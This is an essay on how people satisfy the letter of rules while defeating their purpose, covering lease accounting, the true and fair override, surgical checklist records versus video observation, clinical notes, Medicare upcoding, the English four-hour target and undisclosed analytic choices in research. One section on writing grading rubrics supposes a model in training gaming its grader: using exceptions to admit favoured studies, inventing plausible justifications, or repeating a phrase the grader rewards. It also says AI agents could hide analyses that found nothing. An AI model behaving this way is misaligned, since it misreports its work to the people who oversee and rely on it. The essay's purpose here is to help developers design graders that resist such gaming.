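One response to Enron and Lehman is to replace thresholds with general principles. A standard would state its purpose instead of a percentage, and the accountant would judge whether the accounts achieve that purpose. In most experiments, people with short-term incentives report less aggressively under such a standard. But one team found the opposite when it gave participants long-term incentives, and the effect on real company accounts looks small.

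### Why literal reading invites evasion

The legal scholars Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan wrote in 1991 about creative compliance, which means arranging one's affairs to fit a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. McBarnet's *After Enron Will "Whiter Than White Collar Crime" Still Wash?* (2006) describes how a company can take a practice that might be criminal in one legal form, repackage it in another and claim it is lawful.

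Leases are a simple example. A company that leases an aircraft for most of its useful life is in much the same position as one that borrows to buy it. For decades, US rules made the company record the lease as an asset and a debt (a "capital lease") if it met any of several tests, one of which was a term of at least 75% of the aircraft's economic life. Otherwise the company could treat the payments as rent (an "operating lease") and record no debt. A company that wanted to keep the debt off its balance sheet could therefore negotiate a term of 74%.

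This works only if whoever applies the rule reads it literally. Schauer (1988), in *Formalism*, describes formalism as a rule's language narrowing the choices of the person applying it. If an auditor may ask only whether the term reaches 75%, a lawyer can design the lease to fall just short. But Schauer defends formalism, arguing that language sometimes should restrict decision-makers. If auditors could set aside the 75% test to catch an evasive lease, they could also do so to please a client.

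McBarnet doubts that better drafting would end creative compliance. She sees laws as at best guidelines, and expects more disasters like Enron as long as companies are not committed to the law's purpose and clever ways around it are admired in corporate culture.

Principles also tend to turn back into rules. *Enron, Sarbanes-Oxley and Accounting* (Bratton, 2003) traces the 3% rule for outside equity to a 1991 letter from the SEC's chief accountant about a single leasing deal. Audit firms then applied 3% as a fixed test, despite the SEC's repeated objections. An experiment by Boyle with 191 managers suggests one reason. Under a less precise standard, managers had a higher opinion of an audit when the auditor justified corrections by industry norms, which gives auditors a reason to copy what other firms do.

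### Two ways to override the wording

Accounting and tax law have each tried adding a general duty to detailed rules. In the UK, company accounts must give a "true and fair view", and a company must depart from an accounting standard if following it would prevent this. FM magazine's *UK regulator* reports that the Financial Reporting Council reaffirmed in 2014 that the duty is fundamental to both UK and international standards. But in The CFO's *True and fair override 'alive and kicking'*, the UK's Accounting Standards Board describes this override of the standards as available only in very rare circumstances.

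Another weakness is that the company's own managers prepare the accounts and decide when to invoke the override. When UK public companies have quantified their departures from the rules, those departures have tended to increase reported income and equity. Some may have been right, but the override can also help produce the misleading accounts it is meant to prevent.

Tax law uses general anti-avoidance rules, which let the authorities cancel a tax advantage even when the taxpayer has complied with every specific provision. Under the UK version, in the Finance Act 2013, an arrangement is abusive if entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the tax provisions. Relevant circumstances include the principles behind those provisions and whether the arrangement involves contrived or abnormal steps. A similar test in accounting would probably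 have caught Repo 105, because its extra collateral was unnecessary.

This rule gives the power to look past the wording to different people. The tax authority has to invoke it and bears the burden of proof, an advisory panel gives an opinion, and a court can decide the case. The taxpayer cannot use it to escape an inconvenient rule. But a test of reasonableness leaves honest taxpayers less certain about how the law applies to them.

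### What auditors saw their clients do

Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, asked 253 auditors at one large accounting firm to recall clients they believed had tried to manage earnings by steering reported profit towards a desired figure. The auditors described 515 attempts. They required adjustments in 44% of these, and in another 17% they let the figures stand because they lacked convincing evidence that the client was wrong.

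Under precise standards, managers were more likely to structure a transaction to get the treatment they wanted, as with the 74% lease, and auditors were less likely to correct such attempts. Under imprecise standards, the same was true of attempts that involved no structuring, such as choosing a convenient estimate.

The survey supports the claim that precise rules encourage engineering, but it doesn't show that principles stop earnings management. Managers used whichever method suited the standard, and that was also the method auditors found harder to challenge. The survey covers only attempts that auditors noticed and remembered, so it can't show which kind of standard leads to more manipulation overall.

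### Experiments on standard precision

Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, ran experiments that held the transaction fixed and varied the standard. Nearly 100 US financial executives decided how to report a lease that they could reasonably have classified either way. Some applied a test of whether the lease covered at least 75% of the asset's life, and others applied a test of whether it covered "the major part" of that life. Of the 47 who applied the general wording, 85% recorded the lease as a debt. A smaller share of the 49 who applied the 75% threshold did so, and they agreed less with one another.

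The team also varied the strength of the company's audit committee, the group of directors who oversee its accounts. A strong committee led executives to report less aggressively under the precise standard but made no difference under the general one. Debriefing suggested that executives worried about having to justify the decision to regulators. An executive who stays just below 75% can point to the number, while one who says that 74% is not "the major part" has to defend an opinion.

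Two other experiments, summarised by Hunter, Rose and colleagues in *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, give weaker support for the same conclusion. Psaros and Trotman (2004) asked participants whether a company should consolidate another entity, the same kind of decision that Enron faced with Chewco. Marginally more participants chose not to consolidate under rules than under principles. Peytcheva (2018) used a picture that people can see as a duck or a rabbit, and paid participants more for answering "rabbit". When the picture was clear, the type of standard made no difference. When it was ambiguous, fewer participants answered "rabbit" under principles than under rules.

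Hunter and colleagues then tested whether the result depends on incentives. They gave a lease case to 135 experienced preparers of accounts, more than half of them chief financial officers, and varied both the precision of the standard and whether the company's incentives rewarded short-term or long-term performance. They got the same result as Agoglia and colleagues with short-term incentives but the opposite with long-term ones, when the preparers inflated current income less under the precise standard than under the general one. In a presentation of the work, Hunter reports that concern for the transaction's economic substance helped explain the decisions under short-term incentives but not under long-term ones.

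Participants in all four groups also cut research and development spending by about $1 million on average, apparently to reach an earnings target. Changing the lease standard did not stop them from raising profits this way.

These studies measure how people classify a transaction they are given. Outside the laboratory, the company also negotiates the lease, so it can influence the terms before classifying the lease.

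### Did companies behave differently?

Among 32 companies using US rules in 2009, the median company treated 3% of its leases as debts. Among 32 using international standards, which had the "major part" wording, the median was 10%. But these were different companies in different countries, so the wording may not have caused the gap.

Henderson and O'Brien (2017), in *The standard-setters' toolkit*, studied retail and transport companies in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US. They had a better basis for comparison because Australia and the UK moved to international standards during the study period. Neither an explicit requirement to apply a principle nor the absence of bright-line tests materially increased the use of capital leases.

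This is the most serious evidence against relying on wording alone. One likely explanation is that accountants applied the international standard with the US thresholds in mind, much as audit firms had turned the SEC's view on outside equity into a 3% rule. The executives in the experiments had no such shared practice to follow.

In 2016 the FASB issued a standard that puts most leases on the balance sheet. According to Deloitte's *FASB's New Standard Brings Most Leases Onto the Balance Sheet*, the standard also stopped requiring bright-line tests. But the balance-sheet change probably does more to discourage the 74% lease, because a company can no longer hide the debt by shortening the term slightly.

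### Whether Enron counts against rules

Bratton disagrees with the many commentators who blamed detailed accounting rules for Enron, and points to breaches beyond the 3% test. Enron had to describe its dealings with related parties such as Fastow's partnerships. It also had to disclose guarantees of other entities' debts, even where a loss was unlikely, but it revealed about $4 billion of them only shortly before its bankruptcy. Proper notes would have alerted investors to the guarantee behind Chewco, even if Chewco had met the 3% test.

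Bratton adds that of the 919 corrections US companies announced to their accounts between 1997 and June 2002, few involved the treatments most associated with gaming the rules, such as structured finance and leases. But as he acknowledges, a transaction engineered to comply with the rules gives a company nothing to correct, so a list of corrections can't measure how much harm such transactions do.

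The law professor Frank Partnoy took the opposite view, arguing that Enron had followed the letter of the law in nearly all its deals and that the kind of transaction behind its collapse was still legal. The Raptors partly support him, because Enron left them off the balance sheet even when it restated its accounts. Bratton can be right about the breaches even if the rules were also at fault.

His argument about who applies a principle is harder to answer. A company's managers choose its accounting treatments, and its auditor depends on them for fees. By 2000 the largest audit firms earned about half their revenue from services other than auditing, up from 13% two decades earlier. An auditor with a rule can at least refuse by pointing to the text, but an auditor with only a principle has to defend a personal judgement against the client's. Consistent with this worry, Nelson and colleagues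 found that auditors were more likely to require corrections from small clients, which presumably had less leverage over them.

Bratton also compares auditors with judges. When a court applies a vague standard, it publishes its reasons, so outsiders can criticise them and later cases can build on them. Auditors and their clients apply accounting principles in private. Even David Tweedie, who chaired the international standard-setter and favoured principles, told Congress that the approach would not work unless auditors were committed to resisting client pressure.

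In a 2003 study for Congress, SEC staff found that standards consisting only of principles are hard to enforce, but that detailed rules often give companies a way around a standard's intention. They recommended that each standard state its objective, give enough detail for people to apply it consistently, keep exceptions to a minimum and avoid percentage tests.

### What principles demand of the judge

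A precise rule is easy to check, and two competent people should usually reach the same verdict. But an evader can also see exactly what to design around. A principle is harder to evade this way, but the judge needs more information and skill to apply it, and must be free to give an unwelcome answer. A theoretical paper, also called *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, concludes that enforcement deters less if the enforcer has a fixed budget and each case under a principle requires more investigation.

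The distinction is less clear in practice. Wan, Drum and Liu (2022), in *The Relationship between Principles-based Accounting Rules and Audit Fees*, found that auditors charged less where a company's standards were more principles-based, especially where its governance was strong. Precise wording doesn't guarantee agreement, as the executives with the 75% threshold showed. Cunningham (2007), in *A Prescription to Retire the Rhetoric of "Principles-Based Systems"*, objects to labelling whole systems as principles-based or rules-based, since the choice applies to individual provisions.

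### Writing criteria for a model

The same is true of a rubric, which can mix precise and general criteria. In the iron-supplement review, the reviewer may relax the question whenever no study survives the screening. A developer could tighten that step in several ways:

| Criterion | How an unsound review could still pass |
|---|---|
| Relax the question no more than twice. | The model uses both chances to bring in a study with the result it wants. |
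| Relax the question only in ways that keep the answer useful to this reader. | The model gives a plausible reason and the grader accepts it. |
| List every change and the studies it let in, and explain why they apply to this reader. Fail any change whose only purpose is to reach a result. | The model leaves out some changes or invents a convincing purpose for them. |

The third version is closest to what the SEC staff recommended. It states an objective and gives the grader something definite to inspect, but it helps only if the grader can compare the list with the searches and papers. Precise criteria are probably best kept for facts the grader can look up, such as whether a trial assigned treatment at random. Deciding whether an iron trial in pregnant women is relevant to a tired man requires a general criterion and a grader who knows some medicine.

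The history of leases is also a reason to avoid sharp jumps in reward. If a trial counts fully when the model rates its risk of bias "low" but not at all when the rating is "moderate", a small change in one rating can reverse the conclusion. Reducing each trial's weight gradually as its risk of bias rises would reduce the gain from slightly distorting a rating.

A developer could also add an anti-avoidance rule that lets the grader fail a review that meets every item but defeats the items' purpose. The UK's experience with the true and fair override suggests caution about the reverse power, where the grader excuses a missed item because the review seems good overall. A model could learn to argue for exceptions. But a strict ban on exceptions would penalise sound reviews that used an unlisted approach, so it might be safer to send those to a human reviewer with no stake in the pass rate. The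 reviewer's written reasons would also provide the open record that Bratton finds missing in auditing.

The experiments with executives may not carry over to models. General wording seems to have restrained the executives partly because they worried about defending their choice to a regulator later. A model in training is scored repeatedly by the same grader. If that grader always passes a review that contains the phrase "applicable to this reader", including the phrase is in effect the rule, however general the written criterion is.

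## Medical records that report care not given

Most of the deals at Enron and Lehman took place, and the problem was how the companies reported them. Hospital records raise a more basic problem, because staff can record care that nobody gave. Staff can also carry out a required step without achieving anything, such as by reading out a checklist while colleagues do other work. And payment rules or targets can influence what staff write and when they treat patients, even if every entry is true. These problems have different remedies, so it matters which one is behind a good-looking record.

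### Safety checks on paper and on video

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008, and most operating rooms now have to use some version of it. The team should stop three times to go through a list aloud: before anaesthesia (sign-in), before the first cut (time-out) and before the patient leaves the room (sign-out). Some items check facts, such as the patient's identity and allergies. Others are there to make people talk to each other. For example, everyone introduces themselves, and the surgeon describes what might go wrong.

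Brown, Bermingham and colleagues (2021), in *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*, compared two ways of auditing the checklist at a hospital in Adelaide. The patients' notes showed 100% compliance, but observers who watched operations measured 3.5%. The team then replaced the paper form with a reusable laminated one, ran an education campaign, coached staff and adjusted the process in response to their comments. Observed compliance rose to 63%.

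These changes were introduced together, so the project can't show which of them helped. Staff reuse the laminated form for the next patient, so it presumably can't serve as evidence in the file and is useful only as a prompt during the operation. An audit of the notes could not have detected any improvement, because the notes already showed 100% completion at the start. If staff complete the record for every operation, whether or not they made the checks, its likelihood ratio is 1 and a manager can't use it to identify which teams made them.

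Brown's hospital was an extreme case of a wider problem. In *Use of surgical safety checklists in Australian operating theatres*, Giles, Munn and colleagues (2017) found 86% of the checklist marked complete in the records of 11 hospitals, but their observers saw staff complete only 27%. Staff nearly always confirmed the right patient (99%) and the right procedure (97%), but the observers saw them address the instrument count in only 56% of operations.

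The most detailed study is *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025). It compared video of 45 gynaecological operations in a Copenhagen operating room with the 28-item checklist that a nurse ticks on a screen. On average, nurses ticked 89% of the items, but the video showed staff completing 47%. The gap was far larger for some items, such as team introductions, which nurses ticked in 96% of operations but which appeared on video in 7%.

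Staff had done some of the checks that were counted as missing. The researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time. Staff had checked the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, but hardly ever announced it. They also counted the instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, though often too early to qualify. A silent check of the oximeter still serves most of that item's purpose, but introductions have to be spoken.

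Other entries look false. The video showed no sign-out in nine operations, yet the records contained one for 42 of the 45, so staff must have recorded at least six sign-outs that did not take place when they should have. The ticks were also more regular than they would probably have been if staff had ticked each item as it happened. In 31 operations, staff ticked the same 12 of the 15 sign-in items. One of those items was whether the essential scans were on display, which somebody mentioned in only one of the 45 operations.

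Rennie, Soenens and colleagues (2026), in *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR*, found almost the same gap in 212 procedures on blood vessels at a Belgian centre. Teams reported completing 95.5% of the time-out items, but video showed they had completed 46.8%. The patient's name was practically the only item on which the reports matched the video. More experienced surgeons were less likely to start the time-out or to complete it thoroughly.

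Both video studies used the same commercial recorder, whose maker benefits from such findings, but the two Australian teams used human observers and found larger gaps. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes a smaller gap at a US hospital that had reported 97.6% compliance. Audio recordings there showed that staff executed the checklist precisely 73.6% of the time.

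| Study | What it measured | In records or reports | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Compliance with the checklist | 100% | 3.5% |
| Giles and colleagues | Completion of the checklist's components | 86% | 27% |
| Møller and colleagues | Items completed, all three stages | 89% | 47% |
| Rennie and colleagues | Items completed, time-out only | 95.5% | 46.8% |
| US hospital in Patient Safety Solutions | Checklist executed | 97.6% | 73.6% |

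The observed figures are not comparable with one another, because a strict measure can fail a whole checklist over one missing item, but they are all lower than the recorded ones. *Mining the Gap*, Turley and Brindle's (2026) commentary on the Belgian results, gives a likely reason. In a routine audit, the person who reports compliance is also a member of the team and may be under pressure to report that it complied.

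### Examinations that observers did not see

Doctors' notes have a similar problem. For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (2019), Berdahl, Moran and colleagues followed nine trainee emergency physicians through 180 patient visits at two US teaching hospitals. The physicians thought the study was about how they spent their time. Three others withdrew after learning its real purpose. Observers wrote down which parts of the body the physicians examined, and the researchers listened to recordings to find out which symptoms came up.

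A typical note listed 14 body systems as covered by the physician's questions, but a typical recording included questions about only five. The recordings confirmed 38.5% of the systems in the notes. Much of the gap came from a stock statement that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as covering all 14. When they ignored that statement, the confirmed share rose to 54.2%. For physical examinations, they checked only entries describing actions an observer could have seen, such as listening to the lungs, and confirmed 53.2% of the systems.

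The unconfirmed examinations were mostly ones that the patient didn't obviously need:

| Reason for visit | Unconfirmed examinations of the relevant region | Unconfirmed examinations of ears, nose and throat |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 4 of 38 (11%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| Abdominal or genitourinary symptoms | 3 of 55 (5%) | 27 of 33 (82%) |

So the physicians seem to have examined the parts of the body that mattered and recorded the rest without examining them. Nine trainees from one programme are a small sample, and most of the observers were undergraduates, who may have missed a quick examination. But they should be about as likely to miss an examination of one part of the body as another, so missed examinations can't easily explain a difference this large.

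The direct harm to these patients was probably slight, but the notes are a poor guide for anyone who relies on them later. A doctor who reads that a patient's throat was normal last week can't tell whether anybody looked. A developer who used such notes to teach a model what a thorough examination involves would be teaching it partly from examinations that never took place.

### Reading the list to an inattentive room

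Accurate records of the checklist would solve only part of the problem. Researchers distinguish adherence (whether staff went through the items) from fidelity (whether they did so as intended). In the Copenhagen operations, every team carried out a time-out, but on average only 77% of the people in the room had stopped what they were doing. Using video, Riley, Etheridge and colleagues (2023) got a similar figure of 75.5% in *Remote assessment of real-world surgical safety checklist performance*, and only 54.6% for the debrief at the end.

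*A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals* reports that staff at British hospitals used the checklist in every procedure the researchers observed and completed all the documentation, even though some people were distracted, dismissive or absent during the checks. In a hospital in a low-income country, by contrast, a nurse might tick the boxes from his own impression of what had happened, without speaking to the team.

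Better adherence does not necessarily bring better attention. Hannam, Glass and colleagues (2013), in *A prospective, observational study of the effects of implementation strategy on compliance*, watched 100 operations at each of two neighbouring hospitals. The first had taken part in the WHO's original trial of the checklist, and its staff carried out the time-out in 99% of operations. The second had introduced the checklist on its own, and its staff did so in 48%. But at least two of the professional groups took an active part more often at the second hospital. The researchers link this to who led the checks. Nurses always led them at the first hospital, while surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses shared the job at the second. An auditor counting completed time-outs would strongly prefer the first hospital, perhaps rightly, but would miss the wider participation at the second.

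It is hard to say how much poor attention harms patients. Periop Leader reports a study of 591 operations in which adherence was nearly the same in cases with delays (96.3%) and without them (95.6%). Fidelity was 77.1% in the delayed cases and 80.5% in the others. This difference in fidelity is small, and the study was observational. The main cause of delay was missing equipment, which is less serious than injury to a patient.

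A direct test is to put a mistake into the checklist and see whether anyone objects. *Surgical safety checklist* (Tartaglia and Matos, 2022) describes such an experiment by Muensterer and colleagues, involving 120 children's operations. During the time-out, the surgeon deliberately gave a wrong name, procedure, side or allergy. Somebody spoke up about 54% of the errors. Anaesthetists made 64% of these corrections, and medical students made 1%.

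An ordinary audit would have counted those time-outs as complete, including the 46% in which nobody corrected the mistake. Staff may not have been listening, or a junior nurse may have noticed the error but not dared to contradict the surgeon. The risk to the patient is the same in both cases, but the hospital would need different remedies, because coaching people to pay attention would do little for a nurse who is afraid to speak.

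### Ritualism in nursing homes

John Braithwaite, Toni Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite (2007) call this kind of behaviour "ritualism" in *Regulating Aged Care*, which draws on fieldwork in nursing homes in Australia, England and the United States. They take the term from the sociologist Robert Merton. A ritualist accepts and carries out the official means of reaching a goal but has lost interest in the goal. Suppose an inspector finds that too many residents are falling. The home can respond by writing a policy on falls, holding a training session and filing the attendance sheet. The record is accurate because the session took place, but the residents may go on falling.

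Ritualism differs from the creative compliance that McBarnet and Whelan found in business. A company that negotiates a 74% lease knows the rule's purpose and is trying to defeat it, whereas a ritualist may sincerely believe that the paperwork is the job. Ritualism is therefore hard to find by looking for bad intentions. It is also a better analogy than creative compliance for a model in training, which can learn to produce the expected steps simply because a grader rewarded them.

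*Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) argues that regulators can cause ritualism themselves by writing too many rules. In the period studied, American nursing homes had to meet more than 500 federal standards, while Australia had replaced its detailed rules with 31 broad ones, such as providing a homelike environment. The Australian standards looked vague, but independent raters agreed closely when they applied them. American inspectors could not check 500 things on one visit, so each concentrated on a different selection, which made the system unreliable even though the individual rules were precise.

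The comparison is limited because the two countries also trained and organised their inspectors differently. The Australian inspectors reached their ratings by talking to residents and staff, and they would probably have agreed less if they had read files instead. Still, a developer with a rubric of several hundred items might have the same trouble, especially if the grader can't attend to them all.

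### Notes written for payment

Whoever pays for care sometimes creates the incentive to fill a record. From 1995, Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, tied doctors' payments to the contents of their notes, so a note that covered more body systems could support a higher charge. This incentive, together with software that automatically fills in a normal examination, could plausibly explain the extra systems that Berdahl and colleagues found, although they did not test this. The notes they studied were about as inaccurate with a scribe's help as without it.

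Copying is another quick way to fill a note. *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (Wang, Khanna and Najafi, 2017) traced the text of about 23,600 hospital notes at a California medical centre. Clinicians had typed only 18% of it, copied 46% and imported 36%, for instance from lists of medicines. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp and colleagues, 2022) found that half the text in over 100 million notes at another US health system duplicated earlier text about the same patient.

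Much of this copying is harmless, since facts such as a childhood operation don't change from day to day. It is dangerous when a finding can change. If a doctor writes on Monday that a patient's lungs are clear, and colleagues copy the note until Thursday, a statement that was true on Monday may now be false, even though nobody invented anything. A reader who sees the same finding on four days may also take it for four examinations.

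Medicare stopped using the length of the history and examination to set payment for office visits in 2021 and for emergency visits in 2023. This removed the incentive to record longer ones, but *Early Changes in Billing and Notes After Evaluation and Management Guideline Change* (Apathy et al., 2022) found little change in note length in the months after the first reform. Templates and habits outlast the rule that produced them. Accountants similarly seem to have kept the US lease thresholds in mind under international standards.

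### Diagnoses that raise payments

Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that private insurers run, creates a different incentive. The government pays the insurer a monthly amount for each member, adjusted for the diagnoses on the member's record. If the basic payment is $1,000 a month and a diagnosis of heart failure raises it by 30%, the insurer collects an extra $3,600 a year once a doctor records heart failure, whether or not anybody treats it. The adjustment has a sensible purpose, because insurers would otherwise try to avoid sick people, but it also rewards them for searching for diagnoses. Critics call this upcoding when the diagnosis is exaggerated or unsupported.

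In October 2024 the Inspector General of the US health department examined diagnoses that insurers had reported only from health risk assessments, which are often home visits, or from related chart reviews. No other record of a visit, test or treatment that year mentioned the condition. The Inspector General estimated that these diagnoses led to $7.5 billion in payments for 2023. Either many of the diagnoses were wrong and the payments improper, or the people had serious conditions and went without care for them.

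The Justice Department has pursued cases in which insurers allegedly changed medical records after the fact. In January 2026 it announced that affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, a large insurer and hospital group, would pay $556 million to settle claims about their Medicare Advantage diagnoses. The government alleged that Kaiser pressed doctors to add diagnoses to their notes after a visit, sometimes months later, including conditions unrelated to the visit. The settlement did not establish liability.

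A false diagnosis is a false record, like a tick for a sign-out that never happened. But an insurer can also gain by listing true diagnoses more thoroughly than an ordinary doctor would. An auditor who checked each diagnosis against the patient would pass them all, yet the insurer's members would still look sicker, compared with everybody else, than they are. Medicare partly allows for this by cutting payments to all Medicare Advantage plans by a fixed percentage. The cut saves money, but it takes the same percentage from a plan that codes modestly as from one that codes everything.

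### The four-hour target

In England, the government used targets where the United States used payments. In 2000 it promised that by the end of 2004 nobody would spend more than four hours in a hospital emergency department. It also published star ratings for hospitals, and managers whose hospitals did badly could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) analyses what followed.

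The reported share of patients who stayed longer than four hours fell from about 23% in 2002 to about 5% by the spring of 2004. But hospitals had learned when and how the government was measuring them. The 2003 ratings used performance in a single week in March. Doctors reported that some departments brought in extra staff for that week and cancelled planned operations. Others left patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the clock started only when the patient came in.

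None of this required a false entry, because a patient who spent an hour in the ambulance and three and a half hours indoors did leave the department within four hours of entering it. Ambulance crews had eight minutes to reach the most urgent calls, and Bevan and Hood found recorded times clustered just below that limit, which suggested that somebody had altered them. They argue that any target system depends on two assumptions, that the part it measures can stand for the whole and that gaming will not be large enough to spoil this. The government had put little effort into checking either assumption.

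The target may still have done more good than harm. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) also found that departures bunched just before four hours and that hospitals admitted more patients to meet the deadline. But it estimated that the target cut waits for affected patients by about 20 minutes and their mortality by 14%. These estimates depend on reconstructing what would have happened without the target. Evidence of gaming shows that the measured figure is unreliable, but the effect on patients has to be measured separately.

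### Whether hollow compliance explains the Ontario result

The same warning applies to the surgical checklist, although there is evidence that it works as well as evidence of poor use. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the WHO checklist in eight hospitals around the world. After the hospitals introduced it, deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed.

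A later Norwegian trial had a stronger design, introducing the checklist in five surgical specialties at two hospitals one after another, in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each adopted the checklist. Complications went from 3.86% to 3.82% and deaths from 0.71% to 0.65%, but neither change was statistically significant.

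Critics replied that Ontario's hospitals had not really used the checklist. The 98% compliance figure came from the hospitals' own reports, as Møller and colleagues recount. Most hospitals had adopted the WHO version without adapting it, and staff received written material but no formal training. The hospitals also had a reason to report high compliance, because every Ontario hospital that performs surgery must report its checklist use to the government and the public, according to The Ottawa Hospital's *Surgical Safety Checklist*. Urbach also co-authored *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, an interview study of 51 operating-room staff. Most of the staff described incomplete and inconsistent use, and several mentioned colleagues marking the checklist complete when it wasn't.

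A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose the checklist reduces complications by 36%, as in the WHO study, but only in operations where the team uses it properly. In Ontario, the adjusted estimate was a 3% fall in complications, with a 95% confidence interval from a 10% fall to a 3% rise. Under that assumption, even a 10% fall would mean that teams used the checklist properly in little more than a quarter of operations.

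Hollow compliance would therefore have had to be severe to explain the result on its own. Videos showed teams in Copenhagen and Belgium completing almost half the items, and if half the items bring half the benefit, that would not be low enough. The 27% that Giles and colleagues observed would be just about low enough. The result for deaths is easier to explain this way. The WHO study found a fall of 47% and the Ontario interval includes a fall of up to 20%, so q could be as high as 43%.

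Evidence from Norway supports the idea that proper use matters, though less clearly than it first appears. Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality*, reanalysed 3,702 operations from three of the trial's specialties. After the checklist arrived, surgical infections fell from 7.4% to 3.6%. Teams also gave antibiotics before the first cut more often, which is the right time to give them:

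| Operations | Antibiotics before the first cut | Antibiotics only after it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the checklist | 54.5% | 12.5% |
| After its introduction, all three parts used | 68.5% | 8.2% |
| After its introduction, no part used | 46.1% | 33.2% |

The difference between the bottom two rows is not a reliable measure of the checklist's effect. Antibiotic timing was worse in operations where teams skipped the checklist than in operations before it was introduced. Neither group used a checklist, so its absence can't explain why timing was worse. The teams that skipped it were probably dealing with different cases, perhaps more urgent ones. Comparing all operations before and after the checklist was introduced is safer. In that comparison, timely antibiotics rose by less, from 54.5% to 63.1%, and the odds of infection still fell by about half after adjustment.

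Antibiotics explain little of that fall. Haugen and colleagues estimate that giving them before the first cut roughly halves the odds of infection, so extending this to another 9% of patients would reduce infections by only about 5%. Better communication may explain some of the rest, and so may the attention the trial brought. Members of the implementation team gave advice in the operating rooms and put up posters showing each unit's compliance. Here too, staff recorded their own use of the checklist, but they had less opportunity to tick boxes for checks they had skipped because somebody was watching.

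Poor use therefore explains Ontario's result only partly, at best. Its hospitals also had less room to improve, with a death rate before the checklist about half that of the WHO's hospitals, and the WHO study may have overstated the benefit. The WHO and Norwegian teams also measured what a checklist does when people work hard to introduce it, while Urbach and colleagues measured what happened when a government required it and hospitals reported that they had complied. Ontario is the closer comparison for somebody deciding whether to impose a written norm on many organisations, and the box-ticking there should be counted as part of the result.

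## Research that follows the stated method and still misleads

Scientific norms require a researcher to state a hypothesis, use an accepted test and report certain facts, but they leave open many other choices that can determine the result. A researcher can therefore follow the stated method, report only true figures and still mislead readers by leaving out the analyses that found nothing. AI agents that analyse data can do the same, and can try far more analyses.

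### How open choices produce false findings

Suppose a researcher registers the hypothesis that iron supplements reduce tiredness and then runs a randomised trial. The registration doesn't say how to measure tiredness, and participants have filled in five questionnaires about it. Some participants also skipped their pills, and the researcher could defend either including or excluding them. With five measures and two ways of handling the skipped pills, the researcher has ten possible analyses.

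By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. This means that if iron had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance less than 5% of the time. One analysis chosen in advance therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive. With ten independent analyses, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

A choice between two statistical models would bring the number of analyses to twenty and raise the chance of at least one false positive to 64%. In a real trial the analyses overlap because they use the same people, so the true figures would be lower but still well above 5%.

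Reporting only the best of several analyses makes a significant result much weaker evidence. If the trial would detect a real effect 80% of the time, a significant result from one planned analysis multiplies the odds that iron works by 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. If the researcher reports the best of ten independent analyses, it multiplies them by at most 1 / 0.40 = 2.5, even though the published paper could look identical.

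Research that follows the stated method can mislead even when the researchers are honest. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, note that looking at the data can influence the analysis even when nobody is trying to get a particular result. For example, a researcher may find that one questionnaire "worked better".

In *Mindless Statistics* (2004), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer describes significance testing as a "null ritual". Researchers test a hypothesis of no effect without saying what their own theory predicts, reject it at the 5% level, and do this every time. This is close to the ritualism that Braithwaite and colleagues saw in nursing homes, because people carry out the procedure without asking whether it suits the question.

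### Registered plans and published papers

Preregistration can close off these choices. The researcher posts a plan in a public archive before seeing the data, so readers can tell which decisions came first. Claesen and colleagues examined the first 23 articles to carry a "Preregistered" badge in the journal *Psychological Science*, published from 2015 to 2017, which had 38 plans between them. The team excluded four plans because they could not find or identify the final version, and seven because the plans lacked basic details such as a sample size or a statistical analysis. They compared the other 27 with the published studies.

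Two studies followed their plans on all six points that the team checked, and one disclosed all its deviations. The other 24 had at least one deviation that the article did not fully disclose. These deviations were most common in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding participants (12).

Many of these changes were probably harmless. Some authors did not mention removing duplicate internet addresses because they considered it standard practice, and others had changed something at a reviewer's request. Claesen and colleagues did not assess how much each deviation mattered, and they say their findings are not evidence of deliberate manipulation. But the badge was a weak guarantee, because authors earned it by declaring that a plan existed, and nobody reviewed the plan. The comparison also favoured vague plans. The team recorded no deviation where a plan was too loose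 to contradict the article, so researchers could have avoided recorded deviations by writing less detailed plans.

Researchers can also meet the norm in form only by registering a study late. *An observational study on the adherence to study registrations* examined 376 registered German studies, most of which tested a treatment or other intervention, and found that only 56% had been registered in advance.

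There is still good reason to think that registration helps. *Preregistration in practice* cites three comparisons of how often psychology papers report a positive result:

| Comparison | Preregistered | Not preregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues (registered reports only) | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | 64% | 79% |

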